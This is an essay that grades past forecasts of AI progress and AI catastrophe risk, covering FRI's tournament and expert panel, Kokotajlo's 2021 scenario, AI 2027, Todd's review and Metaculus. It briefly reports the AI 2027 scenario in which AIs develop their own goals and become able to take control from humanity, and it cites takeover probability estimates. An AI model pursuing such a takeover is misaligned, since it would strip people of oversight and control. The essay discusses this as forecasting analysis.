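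A forecaster's confidence also needs a separate grade. In an assessment Karnofsky describes, about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate. Muehlhauser read the forecasts as claims of 90–95% confidence and judged the book grossly overconfident. If Kahn and Wiener had meant 90% each time, their Brier score would be 0.45, whereas the same forecasts made at 45% confidence would have scored 0.25. Karnofsky concludes that past futurists could make interesting predictions that were reasonably likely to come true, but didn't know how likely they were.

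We have no short-range record for any of these writers to compare with their long-range one, so their grades can't show whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. Luu found that people who knew a field deeply and had learned from their errors did better than those who applied one big idea to everything. This agrees with the proliferation results, but he picked most of the successful forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison.

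### Events without a precedent

The proliferation specialists knew what preparations for a bomb looked like because they could study countries that had already built one. People forecasting a catastrophe from advanced AI have no earlier cases to study. A record like the specialists' can show that someone is good at ranking many known candidates, but forecasting a single unprecedented event means estimating its probability, with no other candidates to rank it against.

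Proven skill also doesn't help if the skilled forecasters agree with everyone else. Proliferation specialists put the probability of a nuclear attack at 29% over 50 years and 40% over 100 years, while the other forecasters put it at 30% and 42%. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who forecast better up to 2022 can't reduce our uncertainty about 2047 or 2097. They also fitted a curve to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years, which suggests that proliferation specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after a century. But a constant 50% is easy to beat when events are rare. Always predicting no change would also have beaten it over the first 25 years, with a Brier score of 0.12 against 0.25.

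An evaluator can check these forecasts for consistency before 2097. If the risk is constant, the specialists' 11% over 25 years implies 37% over a century, close to the 40% they gave. The others' 18% implies 55%, well above the 42% they gave. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, but on the proliferation and border questions they found no significant link between expertise and the size of such inconsistencies (p = 0.31). Forecasts can also be consistent with each other while overstating or understating the risk tenfold.

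The researchers' boldest suggestion is to test people on simulated battlefields or financial markets. An organiser can run a simulation thousands of times to find the true probability of a rare disaster, and forecasters can learn within hours whether they were lucky or right. Such a test could identify people who judge rare disasters well in a simulation, but their accuracy would still have to carry over to the real world.

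## Tests on people who forecast AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the same people about the next few years and about 2100, so that it could later check whether those who forecast the short-term questions well agreed on the long-term ones. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some summaries reverse the last two numbers. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate and pandemics, and people who study extinction risks in general.

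Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute couldn't soon pay anyone for being right about 2100. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it tried bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Reciprocal scoring rewards the second of these skills.

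The table shows the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe means at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The AI rows include only AI specialists' estimates. The 12% comes from the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
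| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may come from how fragile they think the world is in general. Estimates also varied widely within each group. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of 2030 at one in a million, while one superforecaster started the tournament at 21.9%.

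Hardly anyone changed their mind in four months. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast, then often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh in their mind. The dozen teammates went by usernames and were mostly anonymous. A better format might have helped, though few people changed their minds in FRI's adversarial collaboration the next year either, and it used video calls.

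The experts weren't a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider AI risk a priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

The numbers may be unreliable too. When FRI surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee expected the answer format to affect experts and superforecasters less, but had no test to confirm this. FRI's research director told Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability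 domains".

### People who predicted others well saw less risk

Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy, who were better at predicting other participants' answers, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have had better judgment, in which case their low estimates deserve extra weight. In earlier tournaments, forecasters who stayed close to the crowd were more accurate, and someone who understands why others disagree has probably considered more arguments.

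Alternatively, they may have held the majority view and assumed that others shared it. Superforecasters outnumbered experts from the start, and the dropout rates suggest that they made up about two thirds of those who finished. Suppose the median participant says 1%, and everyone guesses that the others think as they do. Someone who believes 0.1% misses the median by 0.9 percentage points, and someone who believes 20% misses it by 19. With a squared penalty, the worried person's penalty is about 450 times as large, although neither knows anything about the others, because nobody can be more than one point below a median of 1%. On a logarithmic scale the two misses would be similar, a factor of 10 and a factor of 20, so rescoring the predictions that way would show how much of the result comes from the floor at zero.

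Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the other participants were. This fits the second reading well, since people with unusual views make this mistake when they assume others share them. It doesn't rule out the first, because a person who can't tell that most others disagree may also be unaware of their reasons.

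Researchers could decide between the readings directly by checking whether people with high intersubjective accuracy also did better on questions with known answers. The first answers were available by 2025.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The resolved questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The biggest surprises were in AI. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures. Of these, MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects,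 and QuALITY of questions about long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise measured four times. Counted as a single surprise of average size, they favour the experts by a little under 3 to 1. Neither group did well. On the Olympiad question, the log scores (lower is better) were 3.77 for superforecasters and 2.45 for experts, while a forecast of 50% would have scored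 0.69.

Over all 38 questions, though, the experts had no lead. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Climate technology helps explain why the experts' lead on AI didn't show up in the total. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts on both subjects expected their technology to advance faster than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

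Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. They did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median forecast beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

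FRI then compared each person's accuracy so far with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate people were about as worried as the rest.

### How much the missing correlation shows

A correlation near zero rules out a strong link between accuracy and worry, but a modest one could easily go undetected. The dropout rates suggest that about 110 people finished the tournament. With no true link, a sample of that size would produce a correlation between about −0.19 and 0.19 95% of the time. The accuracy scores also depend heavily on luck. Suppose the true correlation between short-range skill and low risk estimates is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in the scores reflects skill. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, which a study of this size would usually fail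 to distinguish from zero.

The mix of questions also weakens the test. The four AI questions in the table make up about a tenth of the 38. Many of the others were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which is why the no-change rule did so well. A participant could earn a good score by expecting little to happen, whatever they understood about AI. Another weakness is that superforecasters had already qualified by their accuracy, so the differences among them were probably small, and comparing good forecasters with each other gives little evidence about whether to trust a good one over a bad one.

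A simpler reason to expect a correlation near zero is that people more and less concerned about AI give nearly the same short-range forecasts, so they get nearly the same scores. FRI's researchers found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Karger and colleagues likewise found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

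Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who feel freer to do so when they face less risk of embarrassing feedback. That is plausible, and it would count against the worried participants. But an honest forecaster who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also expect nothing unusual in the next three years, so the forecasts alone can't show which explanation is right.

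On the study's questions, superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall, and they were less accurate on the four AI measures. This removes a popular argument from before 2025, that superforecasters' low risk estimates deserved extra trust because they were better forecasters. The results don't vindicate worried experts either, since people with higher risk estimates were no more accurate on the whole. The lack of correlation is also weak evidence against treating intersubjective accuracy as a sign of better judgment. If good judgment in general led people to low estimates, the most accurate participants should also have given lower estimates, but they did not.

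Good forecasters outside the tournament have also reached different conclusions. Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in other contests, estimated a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety was among a handful of top performers in a 2023 contest who gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he agreed with the higher estimates.

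### Late on AI, or wrong about it?

The benchmark misses were mostly errors of timing. Forecasters who gave low probabilities to the scores of 2025 could still expect AI to reach them later. When a score keeps rising, forecasters who underestimate it for a given year also expect it to reach a given level later than it does. The Olympiad question asked for a year, and superforecasters put 97.7% of their probability on dates after 2025.

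The participants also gave date curves for when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his writing on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

| Median probability that Bostrom affirms AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

If Bostrom does so by 2030, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If we split the log score as before, with 2100 as the last date, direction contributes a factor of only 1.2 and timing a factor of 7.7. If he does so between 2050 and 2100, the result will favour the superforecasters by 1.3 to 1. So the two groups largely agreed that AGI would come this century but disagreed about when. But only five AI experts answered, so their curve could have looked quite different with another five.

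An error about timing can still matter for risk. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction by AI before 2100 when asked to suppose that AGI or a similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, which is half of the experts' 3%. A superforecaster who now thinks AI is moving much faster than expected should therefore have become more worried, by their own account, but needn't have reached the experts' level of concern. (The experts would presumably raise their estimates too.)

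Superforecasters also doubted that AI would transform the economy soon. In a survey after the tournament, reported in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, they gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and the experts gave 16%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output rises at least 15% above its previous peak. AI's success at the Olympiad doesn't show who was right about this, because someone can expect AI's abilities to arrive years later than they do and still be correct that its economic effects will be slow.

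A later analysis of the 2022 data suggests that the superforecasters hadn't reconciled their own forecasts. FRI put their forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress into the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. The model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, nine times the superforecasters' direct answer. They may have rejected the model, which would be reasonable. But by the time FRI published the comparison, the price of computing was already outside the 90% confidence range their forecasts had implied.

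### A panel that answers every month

FRI's next project avoids several of the tournament's weaknesses. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks the same people about AI every month, and FRI plans to continue it for at least three years. FRI sent the first survey in the summer of 2025 and published the first results that November. The second survey was answered by 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers and researchers at policy institutes.

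*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel whose members earn more for accurate forecasts under proper scoring rules. Some questions resolved as early as the end of 2025 and others run for decades, so researchers can eventually compare each person's short-range accuracy with their long-range forecasts. All the questions concern AI and its effects, so forecasts on unrelated subjects don't affect the scores. The panelists also disagree enough for scores to separate them, since differences between experts account for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

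Selection remains a problem. The organisers listed about 4,000 experts as possible panelists, and 280 had completed at least one survey by the time the organisers published the first results. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people they had originally wanted to reach, and their main conclusions didn't change. Reweighting can correct for differences in recorded traits such as profession, but not for differences in opinion unrelated to those traits.

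The white paper initially reported one early result without regard to how the question would resolve. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose that description in 2030. Someone who thought rapid progress was impossible should still answer 23% if they were certain that 23% of the panel would mistakenly choose it. FRI corrected the wording after a reader objected. A later question about AGI also depends on the panel's opinion, since it resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. Panelists who forecast a late date will then have a reason to be slow to agree.

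### The panel's record so far

The evidence on LEAP's accuracy comes from individual questions, several of which are about dates that haven't arrived. The table compares the panel's typical forecasts with events. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. A time horizon of three hours at 80% means a model succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

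| Question | Typical forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

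The first three forecasts are the experts' medians. Two Forecasting Research Institute papers report the second and third results: *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the second, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the third. The FrontierMath and work-hours results come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The programming result needs some caution, because a reader pointed out that the model had solved five of 15 problems, so one lucky answer is worth almost seven percentage points. In all four cases, the panel again had the direction right but expected progress to come later than it did, in one case by about five years.

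The panel also forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. According to Aigazine, experts gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. If direction means whether it would happen by 2040, the experts' log score is 0.51 for direction and 1.10 for timing, so about two thirds of their penalty comes from timing. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%, so this question separates individuals much better than it separates professions.

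Todd, a writer on AI and a panelist, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Within LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, with experts expecting slightly more progress where they differed. Superforecasters predicted a time horizon of 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, almost the same as the experts.

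Forecasters don't always underestimate the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a separate survey in which the median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The best model scored 40.7%. Respondents were also close on most of the other benchmarks, though they underestimated the score on one test of hacking ability by 20 percentage points. They were forecasting only a year ahead, so an error about the pace of progress had less time to compound.

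FRI wants to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics. This will be a fairer test than the tournament's, but in a period of fast progress, the top scorers may simply be people who always predict fast progress. The top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, and that optimism looks accurate now, whether or not they had good reasons for it. Questions that enthusiasts could get wrong are a useful check. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by 2026. Someone who predicted both rapid progress in mathematics and slow economic change has shown more skill than someone who predicted only one.

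### Whether the panelists changed their minds

The panel can also be used to track whether people respond to their own misses. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had expected less, moved about twice as far, which roughly halved the gap. Individually, 74% of respondents stayed within one point of their first answer. Nobody had said in advance how much they would update, so it is hard to judge whether they updated enough.

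By then the two groups had nearly the same view of AGI as well. In the spring survey, both gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

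The experts say they would be more worried if AI progressed faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Someone who accepts both figures, ignores the middle scenario, and raises their probability of rapid progress from 25% to 75% should raise their estimate of catastrophe from 4% to 8%. Being badly wrong about the speed of AI is therefore a reason for this person to double their estimate, but most of the disagreement between someone at 0.1% and someone at 25% must have other causes.

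The same survey asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups put a quarter of that probability on the years up to 2031, which implies chances of roughly 16% and 18% by then. Such an event would be a serious warning, but it would favour the superforecasters' forecasts over the experts' by only about 1.1 to 1.

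## Public forecasts of AI progress, scored on direction and date

Many of the best-known forecasts of AI progress come from individuals' essays or interviews and rarely include a probability. The table lists verdicts on five of them as of December 2026. As before, an "early" forecast is one whose date came before the event.

| Forecast | Made | Stated probability | Direction | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
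| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI researcher: how AI would develop up to 2026 | August 2021 | None | Mostly right on technology, wrong on propaganda | Often right to the year, otherwise up to three years late |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: AI automates AI research and overtakes humans during 2027 | April 2025 | None for the whole story | Right so far, main claims still open | Somewhat early on most measures |
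| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | March 2025 | None | Right | Early |
| Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype: a forecast of AI breakthroughs in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | In reply to a July 2025 forecast | None | Wrong | No date given |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054 | December 2024 | 50% (median date) | Right | About 28 years late |

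### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued this way to 2026. He gave no probabilities and fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from his story.

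He went through the results with the editor Clara Collier in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

| Claim | Year in the essay | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI revenue repays training costs within about a year | 2023 | Happened in 2023 |
| The US and China fight over chips with export controls | 2024 | US controls came in late 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases as new factories open | 2024 | The shortage got worse and the factories were delayed |
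| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Happened in 2022 |
| Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | 2025 | Happened by 2025 |
| AI assistants do serious economic work | 2026 | Happened in 2026 |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into political territories | 2024–2026 | Hasn't happened on that scale |

This is a remarkable record for a forecast made in 2021, although Kokotajlo says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. His dates were too late for export controls and Diplomacy but too early for factories, so one forecaster can err in both directions. His predicted mechanism deserves a lower grade. He thought developers would get useful agents by training language models to play games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research.

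Kokotajlo's biggest miss was propaganda. He concedes that he was probably wrong, but adds that the effect could be exactly as large as he predicted without anyone realising it. That is possible, but a forecast earns no credit for an effect that nobody can detect. The essay also refers to "Harris' election" in 2024, but Donald Trump won that year.

In the essay, Kokotajlo challenged anyone who later held its errors against him to produce their own equally detailed story from 2021. That is a fair request for a baseline, but few people seem able to meet it, so we can say that he did well but not how much better he did than other well-informed people would have.

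### AI 2027 and its moving dates

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario written by the same method. In the scenario, AI companies fully automate coding and then AI research during 2027, and by the end of the year they have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The AIs become able to take control from humanity.

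Many readers took the title as a prediction that this would probably happen by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors chose the broad course of events they thought most likely, then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs develop in the story.

The most likely year can also be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 40% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she gives a 75% chance that the event won't happen in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes The Guardian and other newspapers for comparing the group's old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated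 how far its forecasts had moved.

The table shows how the two authors' median dates have changed since publication. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly the same idea applied to all AI research.

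| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
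| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). During the first nine months, Kokotajlo's date for AGI moved about two and a half years later, faster than time was passing. Then the dates started moving earlier again. He published a new date each time, which is much of what we should expect from someone who says he was only early.

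Lifland may have made a different mistake in his earlier revisions, by moving his forecast too little each time. His median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and he then brought it forward five times in a row, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way he will move next, though five moves in the same direction could also be a run of surprises.

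The August forecasts also differ in how easily they could turn out wrong. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives each forecaster's 80% range for the arrival of the automated coder. Kokotajlo's runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. If coding is still not automated in 2031, that will count heavily against Kokotajlo's forecast but barely against Lifland's.

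### The authors grade their own scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured timing in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026, they estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate was between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

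The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

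The 65% depends on how the graders combined such results. They averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 directly would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. Grouping related predictions is reasonable, but the figure varies by almost 20 percentage points across these methods.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%. By then they had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the scenario's clear misses. They also conceded that the mid-2026 chapter, in which China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a top priority, looked wrong. Their worst numerical error was on how much the public cares about AI. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seems much more prominent than the survey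 suggests. They may be right, but calling the test unfair was also one of the defences Tetlock's experts used.

METR then estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, the log score is at least 3.2, and forecasters whom critics accuse of expecting too much too soon this time expected the speed-up much too late. But METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the size of the miss is uncertain.

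The authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Since August their forecasts have applied only if development goes as fast as technically possible. That condition is sensible, but only some of them had assumed it before. If 2027 passes without the predicted AI and companies have slowed down, the authors and their critics will need to agree on how large a slowdown voids the forecast.

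### Ninety percent of code

According to the paraphrase in Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. This hadn't happened by September 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the forecast as missed.

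Amodei was right about direction. By September 2025, usage of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had grown more than tenfold in three months. How early he was depends on whose code is included. AI could write 90% of the code at a leading AI company long before it does at banks or hospitals, and a forecaster who meant the whole world can later claim he meant only his own company, just as Hinton narrowed his forecast from radiologists' jobs to image analysis.

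The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how useful AI is. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. A year later, Anthropic's staff estimated in an internal survey that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, though Lifland and colleagues think this was probably an overestimate. A model could write most of the lines while people spent their time planning, checking and correcting, so a forecast about the share of code can come true without the change in work that made the forecast newsworthy.

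### Sceptics who were late

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that AI would make dramatic progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Marcus gave no date or probability, so nobody can score him on timing. If he meant only that the progress wouldn't come soon, he expected it too late, but if he meant that this kind of AI would never achieve it, he was wrong about direction.

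The AI researchers in the last row of the first table gave a better-defined forecast. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at top conferences, the median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054. OpenAI published its solution about 28 years before that. Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast about chess was wrong by a similar amount in the other direction, with a date thirty years too early.

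Other sceptical forecasts have not been resolved yet. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timelines behind *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that Anthropic's forecast of extremely capable AI by early 2027 will be "clearly falsified by the middle of 2027". This is a good sceptical forecast because it has a deadline and could easily turn out to be wrong.

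The Redwood post does predict some progress by early 2027, including AI that perhaps makes research engineering inside AI companies about twice as fast. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI had already doubled the speed of coding. The sceptic could therefore be right about the main claim but have dated a smaller one slightly too late.

Some sceptics have also revised their dates. François Chollet designed a well-known test of general intelligence for AI and often challenges optimistic predictions. In 2025 he said he now expected AGI sooner, according to *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025).

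### Eighteen months in which most people were too slow

Benjamin Todd's review, published in October 2026, compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself with about 18 months of events, using numerical predictions where possible. Most of the group forecasts were too low, consistent with the monthly panel's record. Company leaders were the main exception. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

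Todd had been more optimistic than most about progress on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, which put it within three percentage points of his 2030 forecast more than three years early.

He did worse on the Millennium problems, giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. His log score is 2.66, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. He explains that he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

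Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted annualised revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

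Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he had treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points, when on a steady exponential trend it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

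The first reason partly excuses everyone whose forecasts were too slow. A forecaster who thinks two trends are equally likely may be right to predict something between them, but will then be too slow on every question if the faster trend continues. Todd's misses on mathematics, coding and revenue are partly one surprise measured several times, as are the results on the 2022 tournament's four AI questions.

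Forecasters look too slow in Todd's selection but too fast in AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 the ledger had settled five. The only hit was a prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses, by Hinton, Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, all expected something too soon. Panels are asked about measurable progress and tend to give cautious medians, while the predictions that get attention are often the boldest.

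### What happened on Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters had shown a similar split some years earlier. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament of 111 questions about AI progress, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had resolved. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each true value fell within the forecast range.

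He found no bias across all the questions combined, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, though that could be chance. The claim that "forecasters underestimate AI" would therefore have been true only of the benchmarks, not of the tournament as a whole.

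Forecasts made further in advance were not clearly less accurate. This is mildly encouraging for long-range forecasters, but the comparison was mostly between questions that resolved in less than a year and those that resolved in about two, so it provides almost no evidence about forecasts for 2100.

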